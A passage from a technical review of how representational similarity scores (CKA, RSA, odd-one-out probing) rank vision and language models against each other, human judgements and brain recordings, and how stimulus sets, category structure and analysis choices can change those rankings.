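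Suppose two models have the centred similarity matrices bC + E₁ and bC + E₂. C is the category part, which they share, and E₁ and E₂ are their individual parts, which overlap neither with each other nor with C. Let the squared entries of each of these three matrices add up to 1, so that b sets the weight of the category part. Only the shared part contributes to the overlap between the models, which is b², and the squared entries of each model's full matrix add up to b² + 1. Hence

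CKA = b² / (b² + 1).

In every case the models agree only about categories, but CKA is 0.9 at b = 3, 0.5 at b = 1, and 0 at b = 0, when all the images come from one category. The weight b grows with the square of the distance between the category means, because dot products do, so doubling those distances raises b from 1 to 4 and CKA from 0.5 to 0.94.

RSA behaves similarly because images from the same category tend to be close together in both systems, and images from different categories far apart. Pairs within a category are also rare, making up only about 5% of all pairs in a set with 20 equally large categories, so a model could arrange the images inside every category wrongly with little effect on its score.

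The structure that real vision models share mostly separates object categories. Mahner and colleagues summarised each of 162 vision models by 50 dimensions that together reproduce its similarities between 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 objects. They measured how consistently each dimension recurred in other models. About 78% of the variance in the most consistent tenth of dimensions was between object categories, while about 71% in the least consistent tenth was within them.

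They also found that the dimensions that recur across models were hardly more important than the others for reproducing a model's own similarity matrix (the median correlation was 0.08). Category structure may therefore make up most of what models share but not most of what each model contains.

### A thousand pictures of dogs

A competition in 2026 showed how much the choice of images can change CKA. Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment at the machine-learning conference ICLR, asked entrants to its Red Team track for 1,000 images on which a fixed set of about 141 vision models would have the least similar representations. The images had to come from ImageNet's validation set or from ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles. An entry's score was one minus the mean CKA over all pairs of models. The contest compared models only with each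 other, not with human judgements or brain recordings.

The winning team, whose method appears in Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used ordinary photographs of dogs, starting from 6,250 ImageNet images of 118 dog breeds and 7 wild relatives of the dog. The team rejected strange or confusing pictures because a varied set would bring in the coarse categories on which all the models agree.

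To choose among these images, they ran them all through 25 models that stood in for the full collection. They scored each image by how much its representation differed across the models and kept the top 5,000. Then they started a set with the 200 highest-scoring images and repeatedly added whichever image lowered the mean CKA most, until the set had 1,000. Next they tried 200,000 random changes to the set by simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. Finally, they made single swaps that improved the result.

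The resulting set scored 0.554, which means a mean CKA of about 0.45. The entry ranked 72nd scored 0.393, for a mean CKA of about 0.61. The team had estimated a score of 0.559 from the 25 stand-in models, so the effect carried over almost fully to models they had not used in the search. An earlier version used only 11 stand-ins, all taking images of the same size, and scored 0.547 against an estimate of 0.584.

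The gap between 0.554 and 0.393 reflects both the use of dogs and the winners' heavy optimisation of which images to show. Re-Align counted 90 attempts on this track, and other teams searched in their own ways. Comparing randomly chosen dog images with randomly chosen ImageNet images would better isolate the effect of dogs.

CKA also stayed well above zero, at 0.45, when the images were restricted to dogs. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), by the winners of both tracks, argues that this restriction removes the category signal entirely. That seems too strong, since the 118 breeds are ImageNet classes and many of the models learned to tell them apart. The 0.45 could come from agreement about breeds, agreement about poses and backgrounds, or CKA's bias when features outnumber stimuli.

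Another accepted entry, Re-Align's *Maximally Disagreeing Images* (2026), searched the whole ImageNet validation set for individual images on which the models disagree. It reduced each of 20 models' representations to 16, 32 or 64 principal components and compared an image's coordinates in one model with its coordinates in another. The three component counts gave almost independent rankings of the images, with correlations of at most about 0.15. Comparing components one by one may produce mostly noise, because the principal components of different networks have no common order or sign. That would explain the low correlations more simply than the entry does, which treats them as a sign that each version adds information. CKA also depends on the relations between images, and a set of images that each cause disagreement can still contain dogs, cars and furniture that every model sorts in the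 same way.

The winning team recommends evaluating alignment on semantically uniform images. For human-likeness scores, that would discard too much information, because people find two dogs more alike than a dog and a car, and a model that doesn't represent them that way is less human-like. But in a single score, agreement on these easy comparisons can hide how well the model matches people on harder ones.

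### Broad categories and the match with people

The same may happen when researchers compare models with people. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into a few very broad classes. To create eight classes, they split the images at the median of each of the first three principal components of representations from CLIP, an image/text model. Each combination of high and low values became a class. A control network had the same architecture, images and training procedure but learned the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes.

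They then used RSA to compare the networks with the THINGS odd-one-out judgements, represented as a 66-dimensional map of the objects. The eight-class network's architecture resembled AlexNet, a small network from 2012, but it beat the control and every other model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, a large self-supervised model. Even networks trained on about 1% of the images beat the control trained on all of them.

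Mehta and Bonner conclude that human-like representations can emerge from surprisingly simple training goals. A less flattering explanation is that training on eight broad classes separates those classes, which raises b, and that this separation improves the score on a test with 1,854 different objects. Their plots fit both explanations. Animals, food and vehicles form distinct clusters in the human map and the eight-class network but blur together in the control.

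They checked whether a few kinds of object were responsible for the result. For each object, they correlated its distances to all other objects in the model with the same distances in the human data. The eight-class network matched the human data more closely than the control did for 82% of the objects, and on average in all ten groups of objects they examined. But most of these distances are between objects in different categories. For example, the group of living things has 205 members, so only 204 of the 1,853 distances for each member, or 11%, are to other living things. The check therefore shows that the benefit is widespread, but not whether the network arranges living things relative to one another as people do.

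The high score is legitimate, because broad groups are a large part of how people judge objects. The choice of groups matters too. A network trained on eight classes based on three simple distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) also beat the 1,000-class control on human judgements, whereas networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels matched the brain recordings poorly. Still, it would be rash to prefer the eight-class network to CLIP as a model of how people compare two breeds of dog. Mehta and Bonner note that recognising finer categories must require learning more than a handful of broad distinctions.

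### When different features give the same distances

Images that resemble each other pixel by pixel, whatever their categories, tend to have similar representations in the early layers of any network, even one with useless weights. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding different noise to all the weights of a trained one. On 20 images, the CKA between their first layers was 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the trained network and a copy trained further on a similar dataset.

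Cui and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the similarity of the raw images, K⁰, and subtracting from each network's similarity matrix K the part that a regression on K⁰ explains:

corrected K = K − αK⁰,

where α is the regression coefficient. The order then reversed, with 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair. With so few images, CKA's upward bias may have contributed to the original 0.99. The correction also helped mainly in early layers. In the last four of the network's eight blocks, neither version of CKA could reliably tell related networks from random ones.

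Researchers can subtract the influence of raw pixels because it is easy to measure. Confounds between more abstract features, such as shape and texture, are harder to find. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) used deliberately rigged examples to show how misleading these confounds can be.

The simplest example from Dujmović and colleagues uses points in a plane. One system judges the similarity of two points by the distance between them, and another by the angle between them as seen from the origin. If one cluster of points lies around (1, 8) and another around (8, 1), the clusters are far apart and in different directions, so the two systems produce highly correlated similarity matrices. If the clusters lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8) instead, they are still far apart but in the same direction,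 so the correlation is low, although neither system has changed. They call the false agreement in the first case a mimic effect and its dependence on the stimuli a modulation effect.

They produced both effects in image classifiers as well. One network learned ten categories from ordinary photographs. Another learned from the same photographs with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. It relied entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly with it and near chance without it. The researchers had placed the pixels close together for categories that the first network represented similarly. On test images with these pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two networks trained on ordinary photographs. The score was much lower when the test images had no added pixels, or when the second network had been trained with pixels in unrelated positions.

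The trick worked with brain data too. Dujmović and colleagues added a small white patch to each image from a study of macaque IT cortex. They placed the patches so that the distances between patch positions mirrored the distances between categories in the monkeys' recordings. A network that relied on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

The researchers had worked out these convenient positions from the recordings, so one could object that they would not arise by accident. Their last study partly answers this objection. They placed the pixels for 92 images of bodies, faces and inanimate objects by hand, using only the hierarchy of categories. For instance, they put pixels for animate things closer to each other than to pixels for inanimate things, and put pixels for faces close together. The resulting RSA score with human IT cortex was again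 as high as that of a network trained on natural photographs, and random positions gave a lower score. Any feature that follows the category hierarchy could produce a similar score, and colour, texture and shape all plausibly follow it to some extent.

These studies prove that two systems can have a high RSA score while using completely different features. As Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, the studies do not prove that published scores arise this way. Their networks were also easy to identify as poor models of human vision, because they could not classify ordinary images. The models in a serious ranking can classify such images, so they are not using the crudest shortcuts, but they may still rely on texture where people use shape.

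Malhotra and Bowers looked for a confound in images that Brain-Score uses. The benchmark aims to measure how well networks model object recognition, and one of its IT datasets shows objects in random poses on random backgrounds. If the predictions reflected only the objects, changing the background should hardly affect them. They fitted the usual regression from network activations to IT responses, then tested it on 168 pairs of images. The network received either the same image the monkeys had seen, as a control, or the same object from the same viewpoint on a different background.

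The share of variance that the regression explained fell by more than half in all four networks tested, so much of the score came from the backgrounds. Malhotra and Bowers point out that the rest may not reflect object recognition either, because the two images still share the object's texture.

This is strong evidence about what the score measures but weaker evidence against the networks. IT neurons may themselves respond to backgrounds, in which case even a perfect copy of IT would predict the recordings less well after a swap, because it would be responding to a background the monkeys had not seen. The experiment also concerns the level of the scores, and all four scores could fall without changing the networks' ranking.

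### Is a confound in the world still a confound?

Defenders of natural images can reply that these correlations also exist outside the laboratory. Animals tend to differ from vehicles in shape, texture, colour and typical background at once. Human vision developed in a world with these regularities, so a model of it should use them too. A stimulus set that removed them would test models under conditions that neither people nor networks normally encounter.

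Mahner and colleagues offer some support for this view. They found that models with more of the widely shared dimensions also better predicted macaque IT activity and human similarity judgements. If the structure that models share were just an accident of the photographs, we would have less reason to expect it to predict brain activity and behaviour. But the human and monkey data involve similar collections of object photographs, so a confound in the photographs could affect both sides of the comparison.

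Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that a representation gets its meaning entirely from its relations to other representations. On that view, two systems with the same similarity structure represent the world in the same way by definition, whatever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues answer that similarity structure changes with the stimuli, so agreement on one set does not guarantee agreement on another. They add that many psychologists and neuroscientists want to know which features a system uses, and this definition leaves that out.

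Testing on natural photographs works well for modest claims. If a model matches people on a broad sample of photographs, it will probably match them on similar ones, which is enough for some purposes. But the match does not show that the model recognises objects by the same means as people. Choosing "natural" images also leaves open which ones to use. THINGS gives a spoon and an aardvark equal weight, though most people see spoons far more often. Much of everyday vision also involves telling apart members of one category, such as faces or mugs, and a set with one photograph per kind of object barely tests this ability.

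### Do the models change places?

If a new stimulus set lowers every score by the same proportion, the ranking stays as it was. The order changes only when models differ in what they get right. Extending the earlier example, let the human similarity matrix be bC + E. Model A shares the human category part exactly, but its individual part is unrelated to the human one. Model B is less accurate about categories, with an overlap of 0.8, but its individual part overlaps with the human one by 0.6. Their CKA scores with people are

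A: b² / (b² + 1)

B: (0.8b² + 0.6) / (b² + 1).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b measures how widely separated the stimulus categories are. At b = 3, model A scores 0.90 and model B scores 0.78. At b = 1, where the categories are less separated, B scores 0.70 and A scores 0.50. The two models tie when b is about 1.7. Real models also changed rank when Muttenthaler and colleagues scored them on human judgements of vehicles alone.

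The broadest evidence on consistency again compares models with each other. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calculated CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including ImageNet and sets of flowers, aircraft and medical images. The values varied considerably between datasets, especially for pairs of middling similarity. The correlation between one dataset's CKA values and another's averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.756 means that when one pair of models is more similar than another pair on one dataset, it is also more similar on a second dataset about 77% of the time.

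The training objective affected this consistency most, while architecture had little effect. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets, and those between image/text models and supervised classifiers were the least. This complicates human-likeness research, which often compares image/text models with supervised classifiers. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that both groups learn particular semantic categories, so their features transfer poorly to images outside those categories. Another possibility they mention is that the self-supervised models had very different training tasks. Similarities within such a mixed group will vary widely, and a wide spread raises a correlation even if the individual values are no more stable.

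Results were consistent across datasets with many kinds of everyday objects, but results on aircraft and medical images matched those on few other datasets. For comparisons between image/text models and supervised classifiers, consistency dropped when one dataset covered many domains and the other only one. The category mechanism would predict this, since a set of only flowers or aircraft removes the broad distinctions that both groups of models have learned.

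Mahner and colleagues tested the order of individual models instead of pairs. They ranked their 162 models by how much of each model's structure recurs in the others, first with THINGS photographs and then with ObjectNet's cluttered scenes. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.81, which is high but still implies that roughly one pair of models in five changes order. Both collections contain many categories, so the test gives little evidence about whether the ranking would hold for images of dogs alone.

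Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, compared 38 networks with recordings from area V4 in three macaques. They fitted regressions to predict the neural responses to pictures of objects against random backgrounds, then tested them on other pictures of that kind and on synthetic abstract patterns. With ResNet-50, the predictions correlated above 0.6 with the responses at 85% of the recording sites for the object pictures, but at only 38% for the synthetic patterns. A regression fitted on the patterns did better on them but barely transferred to the object pictures.

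Despite this large drop, networks that predicted V4 better on the object pictures also tended to do so on the synthetic patterns. The main exceptions were adversarially trained networks, many of which generalized to the patterns substantially better than ordinary networks did. A researcher looking for a model of V4 would probably rule out many of the same weak candidates with either kind of image, but would have more reason to choose an adversarially trained network after testing on the synthetic patterns.

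## How much do preprocessing and analysis choices move the ranking?

Researchers make about ten decisions between recording a model's activations and reporting its score. Several of these can reverse the order of two models even when the stimuli, human data and type of score stay the same. The measured effects come mostly from small sets of models, so they are better evidence that these decisions can change a ranking than of how often they do.

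Höfling and colleagues used a typical pipeline for their fMRI benchmark. They took activations from up to 15 blocks of each network, averaged them over each three-second video clip and compressed them to 5,919 numbers. For RSA, they used correlation distances and averaged the brain responses over repeated viewings. They chose each model's best layer on one set of clips and reported its score on another. Another group could reasonably have changed any of these steps.

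### Choosing the layer

One solution is to fix the layer in advance. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* typically uses the layer before the output for supervised classifiers, the average-pooling layer for self-supervised models and the image encoder for image/text models. This avoids a search over layers, but apparent differences between training objectives may then be partly due to the different kinds of layer used.

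Many brain studies instead try every layer and report the best score. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) does this for every combination of layer and method of pooling over tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes). The best of many noisy scores is usually too high, especially for deeper models, which have more layers to choose from. If each layer's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 12 equally good layers will overestimate the true score by about 0.016, and the best of 50 by about 0.022. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the gap is smaller in practice, but it always favours deeper models. Höfling and colleagues limit this bias by sampling at most 15 blocks.

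Deeper models also tend to be larger. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), the number of layers correlated at 0.94 with the number of parameters, so selection bias alone could in principle make larger models look more brain-like. To check for this, the researchers chose each model's layer using four fifths of the participants and scored it on the rest. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) holds out sounds instead of people. Holding out participants guards against choosing a layer that happens to suit particular people, while holding out sounds guards against choosing one that happens to suit particular stimuli.

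The selection rule does not always matter much. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) found qualitatively similar results whether it compared networks with human fMRI data by fitting each layer to the brain on separate images or by taking the highest correlation over layers and time steps.

### Image size, cropping and pooling

Many networks can process images of different sizes, and the size used can change which network ranks first. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, trained four groups of small networks on images 32 pixels wide, one by backpropagation, the standard method, and three by rules meant to be closer to biology. He left a fifth group untrained. He then used RSA to compare all five groups with the V1 responses of the three THINGS fMRI participants to 720 images, changing only the size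 of the images shown to the networks.

| Network | V1 score at 32 pixels | V1 score at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Untrained | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Predictive coding | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.015 | 0.009 |

With 224-pixel images, backpropagation falls from a tie for first place to third, and the untrained network takes a clear lead. The size of the training images does not seem to explain this, because a ResNet-50 and a transformer trained at 224 pixels also matched V1 best at low resolution. Extra detail in the larger images does not explain it either. When Leutenegger shrank the images to 32 pixels and enlarged them back to 224, which removes the detail, the untrained network led by 0.035, compared with 0.030 for the normal images.

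These scores are all tiny. The brightness of each image, a single number, scored 0.054 against V1, as high as the best network. The participants saw each image only once, and each person's dissimilarity matrix correlated at 0.051 with the average of the other two. The experiment shows that image size can change a ranking, but it is poor evidence about which learning rule is most like V1.

Cropping could have a similar effect, because it may remove part of the object or its background. Leutenegger kept the same central region at every size, so cropping does not contribute to these differences.

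Pooling probably helps explain why brightness did so well. Like many researchers, Leutenegger averaged each feature over all positions in the image. This makes the vectors manageable but discards location, which matters because each V1 neuron responds to a small part of the visual field. A network with a good map of local edges could therefore lose much of its advantage before the distances are computed. He notes that a readout fitted to the full feature map might place the models higher.

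Averaging over time or tokens loses information in a similar way. Höfling and colleagues average over a clip, which keeps what appears in it but drops most of the order of events. This could put video models at a disadvantage. For text, a researcher can average over all tokens or use one special token, and the better option may differ between models.

### Standardising the units and choosing a distance

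The untrained network's lead also depends on whether units are rescaled before the comparison. Leutenegger (2026) reports a later multiverse analysis, which repeats a comparison under many combinations of choices, in revision notes to the resolution study, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, and its companion. If every unit is first rescaled to the same variance, the untrained network's lead of 0.030 at 224 pixels becomes a deficit of 0.011, and image size hardly matters. Backpropagation also leads when a fitted linear readout is used. With Euclidean distances, the untrained network still leads, but its lead no longer depends on image size.

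The original analysis used correlation distances without rescaling, which lets units with highly variable activations dominate. Rescaling weights every unit equally, including units that carry mostly noise. Neither choice is obviously correct. Networks don't use all their units equally, but a unit's scale can be an accident of training that the next layer's weights compensate for.

A small example shows why the distance and the centring matter. Suppose people judge a cat and a dog to be 1 apart and a candelabra to be 4 from each. Two invented models represent the three objects with two units:

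| Object | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Dog | (4, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Candelabra | (0, 1) | (6, 3) |

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the vectors, not their lengths. In model C, the cat and the dog point in the same direction, and the candelabra is at a right angle to both. In model D, the dog and the candelabra point in the same direction. Under Euclidean distance, the pattern reverses. In model C, the cat is 3 from the dog but only 1.4 from the candelabra, while in model D the cat and the dog are close together and the candelabra is far away.

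| Distance used in RSA | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Cosine, after subtracting each unit's mean | −0.43 | 1.00 |
| Euclidean | −0.10 | 0.99 |

Subtracting the means (centring) is enough to reverse the order, even if the distance is still cosine. It moves the origin to the middle of the three objects, which changes every angle but no Euclidean distance. Centring can also change zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy with cosine. Model C gets this triplet right before centring and wrong after it, and model D does the opposite. A paper that reports using cosine similarity but not whether it centred the representations omits a choice that can decide the ranking.

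### Compressing the features and handling noise

Large networks can produce hundreds of thousands of activations per image, so researchers often compress them. Höfling and colleagues used a random projection, which replaces the activations with random weighted sums. They used a mathematical result to choose 5,919 dimensions, enough to keep nearly all squared distances within about 10% of their original values. An error of that size should matter only for models that are almost tied. Principal component analysis is riskier, because it discards directions of low variance, where a model might encode fine distinctions.

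Noise in brain data usually lowers every model's score, but how researchers handle it can also change how the models compare. Leutenegger's main analysis correlated each model with each participant and averaged the results. When each model was correlated with the participants' average matrix instead, the untrained network's lead at 224 pixels grew from 0.030 to 0.042, and the difference in V1 between backpropagation and spike-timing-dependent plasticity was no longer statistically significant.

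Noise can make two people's brain responses look more alike than they are. Two of the three participants had seen the images in the same order, so slow changes during a scanner run affected the same pairs of images in both. In LOC, an area that responds to objects, the correlation between their dissimilarity matrices fell from 0.062 to 0.023 when Leutenegger excluded pairs of images from the same run. Without this step, the noise ceiling would have been too high and the models would have seemed further from it than they were.

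### Too few stimuli and too few neurons

The upward bias of ordinary CKA, described earlier, comes from the diagonal of the similarity matrices, where each stimulus is compared with itself. It can affect a ranking because models differ in width. For random, unrelated systems with N stimuli and Q₁ and Q₂ features, the expected score is about

CKA ≈ 1 / √[ (1 + N/Q₁)(1 + N/Q₂) ].

With 720 images and a brain area of 1,000 voxels, a layer of 512 random features would score about 0.49 and a layer of 4,096 random features about 0.70. The wider layer would rank higher, although neither has any relation to the brain.

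The debiased version leaves out the diagonal. Let K and L be the two matrices of dot products between stimuli with their diagonals set to zero, kᵢ and lᵢ the sums of their rows, and k and l the sums of all their entries. Then

H(K, L) = [ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (N − 2) + kl / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) ] / ( N(N − 3) ),

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √[ H(K, K) · H(L, L) ].

The first term sums the products for pairs of different stimuli. The other two account for centring without reintroducing the diagonal. Unrelated systems now score about zero on average, and individual scores can be slightly negative.

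*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* tests ordinary and debiased CKA on two convolutional networks and the THINGS brain recordings. As a control, the researchers shuffled the brain responses so they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer with both real and shuffled data. For V1 fMRI, the real data scored only slightly higher than the shuffled data, and for MEG the two were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the real fMRI data, and it showed no match for MEG. Without the control, a researcher using ordinary CKA might have reported a convincing match with MEG when there was none.

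Debiased CKA has a problem of its own, because an experiment records only a few of the neurons in a brain area. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that this makes the score too low:

debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √[ (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂) ].

For each system, Q is the number of neurons sampled and γ is the effective number of dimensions, which is high when variance is spread over many directions. If a brain area has 100 effective dimensions and the experiment records 100 neurons, the score is only about 71% of its true value, even if the other system is fully sampled. Tests on random data do not reveal this problem, because the true score is zero and scaling it down does not change it.

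Chun and colleagues derived an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling and tested it on recordings from two macaques with about 1,000 electrodes each. They compared separate sets of electrodes from the same area of the same animal, where the true CKA should be 1. Existing estimators gave scores well below 1 that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1. When they compared the two animals, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. Two convolutional networks also matched IT less well than V1, but relative to the match between animals, their scores were about the same in all three areas. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) also finds that CKA falls as fewer neurons are sampled.

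The effect on a ranking is smaller than the effect on the scores. If every model is compared with the same electrodes, the brain's part of the formula lowers all the scores by the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged. The order can change if researchers also sample the models' units or average over brain areas with different numbers of electrodes. The upward bias of ordinary CKA is a bigger problem for rankings because it depends on each model's width.

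A more general remedy is to measure chance directly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the stimuli of one system, recompute the score many times and find the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a metric with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

A raw score of 0.70 with a τ of 0.60 becomes 0.25, and a raw score of 0.65 with a τ of 0.40 becomes 0.42, which reverses their order. If the raw score is the best over all layers, each shuffled score must also be the best over all layers. This also corrects for the advantage deep models get from having more layers to choose from.

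Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, without human data. Linear CKA with the vision models correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For a metric that counts how many nearest neighbours two systems share, the correlation stayed near 0.85, so not all of the trend was an artefact. Calibration assumes that the stimuli are interchangeable, which is not true of the frames of a film, for example. Chance levels matter for brain data as well. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compares vision and language models with fMRI and finds that the raw scores change with model size, but that the chance level changes almost in step.

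### The context of a comparison

Models usually give each image one fixed representation, but people's judgements depend on what else they see. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a dataset in which participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The paper turned each trial into odd-one-out triplets of the two chosen images and one of the other six, with the central image as context. In one triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model without context groups the two vehicles, but people who saw a deer in the centre chose the dog and the cart, which made the canoe the odd one out.

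Born and colleagues tested three vision models, each in its original form and in a version already tuned on human similarity judgements. They fitted one linear transformation of the representations to the human choices, then added a second component that reweights the features according to the context image.

| Model | As it is | Fitted, no context | Fitted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
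| DINOv2, human-tuned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, human-tuned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, human-tuned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context adds about 7 to 10 percentage points, far more than the 1.6 points that separate the top five models without it. It also changes their order. The original SigLIP rises from fifth place to third, and the original DINOv2 drops from third to fifth. The exact places are uncertain because the differences reported in the paper's statistical appendix don't quite match this table. By the appendix's figures, the original SigLIP rises only from fourth to third, but it overtakes the human-tuned ViT either way.

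Some of the models' apparent failure to match people may therefore come from missing information, since the people saw the central image and the models did not. But the context component also has many parameters fitted to about a million human trials, so the higher scores reflect both the model and the component. The triplets also rest on the assumption that the two images people picked as most like the central one are the most similar to each other, which is not guaranteed.

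### Prompts, answers and activations

For language models, researchers first have to decide whether to measure similarity using the models' answers or their activations. Studdiford and colleagues used answers. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) scores activations on more than 450,000 of the THINGS odd-one-out choices. These activations still depend on the prompt, because the researchers obtained each concept's representation by showing the model example descriptions paired with words.

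Studdiford and colleagues also compared versions of the same models from different stages of training. OLMo 7B scored 0.18 before instruction tuning, 0.35 after its first stage and 0.24 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.36 to 0.30 after the first stage, then rose to 0.42 after the final one. Scoring the same versions from their activations would help show whether their concepts changed or only the way they answered.

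The wording of the question could matter as well. Studdiford and colleagues asked every model in the same words which item was "most similar", adding only "Answer:" for models without instruction tuning. That wording may suit some model families better than others, and testing only one wording cannot show by how much. "Similar" is also ambiguous. In examples from *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), most people matched "cat" with "meow", while the language models chose "rat". People seemed to go by association and the models by type, though the paper cautions that a few examples cannot establish this. A prompt that specified one kind of similarity might change some models' choices more than others'.

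The comparison method can change how similar models appear to people, even when the answers are the same. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) finds relatively strong agreement between models and people when it compares their judgements of sentences directly, but much weaker agreement when it uses RSA to compare the pattern of similarities between sentences.

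### Thousands of defensible pipelines

The number of combinations grows quickly. For RSA with a vision model and fMRI data, suppose a researcher considers:

- three ways to choose the layer (fixed, best overall, best on held-out data)
- two image sizes
- pooling over positions or keeping the full map
- standardising the units or not
- compressing the features or not
- three distances (cosine, correlation, Euclidean)
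- three correlations between the matrices (Pearson, Spearman, Kendall)
- individual or averaged participants
- all pairs of stimuli or only pairs from different scanner runs

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,728 pipelines, and every option on the list either appears in published studies or would be easy to defend. Some combinations will give almost identical results, so the number of meaningfully different rankings is smaller.

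No one appears to have run a large leaderboard through a grid like this. The multiverse analysis behind Leutenegger's revisions comes closest, but it compares untrained networks with trained ones in V1 rather than ranking dozens of strong models. Whether the untrained networks did better there depended on the pipeline. In LOC, by contrast, the network trained with backpropagation kept its small lead over the untrained one at every normal image size and with standardised units, but lost it when images had been shrunk and enlarged again.

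## Can the scores tell the best models apart?

Human-likeness scores separate strong models from weak ones, but they are much less reliable for identifying the best of the strong ones, especially when researchers first fit each model to human data. Avitan and Golan fitted 30 vision models to the THINGS triplets, and the five best had odd-one-out accuracies between 60.5% and 61.2%. Without fitting, the same five ranged from 41.9% to 50.3%, so fitting removed nearly all of the differences between them.

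### Why fitting brings the scores together

Suppose two invented models each have one unit that responds to animals and one that responds to large things:

| Image | Model E (animal, large) | Model F (animal, large) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Elephant | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Truck | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |

With dot products as similarities, model E gives the elephant and the truck a 9 and the elephant and the mouse only a 1, so it pairs the elephant with the truck and makes the mouse the odd one out. Model F pairs the two animals and sets aside the truck, as most people presumably would. The models have the same features in different proportions, and fitting the matrix W can remove that difference. If W triples E's animal unit and divides its size unit by three, E's vectors become identical to F's, and the two models get the same score.

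A full W can also mix units, so any weighted sum of them becomes a feature. But it cannot restore a distinction the layer has lost, so if a network gave the mouse and the elephant the same activations, no W could separate them. After fitting, models therefore differ mainly in what information they carry, and strong networks probably carry much of the same information.

Avitan and Golan add a temperature T to the choice rule of linear probing. For images a, b and c,

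p(c is the odd one out) = exp(S(a,b)/T) / [sum of exp(S/T) over the three pairs],

where S holds the dot products of the transformed representations and T sets how random the choices are. Model F's similarities are 9, 1 and 0, so it chooses the truck more than 99.9% of the time at T = 1 but only 67% of the time at T = 6. They also changed the penalty on W. Muttenthaler and colleagues had penalised its squared entries. A strong penalty of this kind shrinks W toward zero and makes all three answers equally likely. Avitan and Golan instead used the penalty

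R(W) = min over γ of ‖W − γI‖²,

which pulls W toward a multiple of the identity matrix I, and so toward the model's zero-shot answers.

The table gives their results on human judgements for their main set of 20 models, with increasingly flexible versions of W.

| Form of W | Average accuracy | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 43.2% | 36.9% | 53.7% |
| Diagonal (rescales units) | 49.4% | 39.9% | 55.8% |
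| 30 columns | 55.7% | 51.2% | 59.4% |
| Full | 55.5% | 50.7% | 59.6% |

Fitting raises the average score by 12 points and shrinks the gap between the best and worst models from 17 points to 9. It also changes their order. A large vision transformer trained to classify images scored 5.9 points higher than the ResNet-50 version of CLIP zero-shot, but 0.3 points lower after full fitting. A SimCLR model rose from 17th place to fifth. The full matrix, which has about a million entries for a layer of 1,024 units, did no better on average than a matrix with 30 columns and about 31,000 entries.

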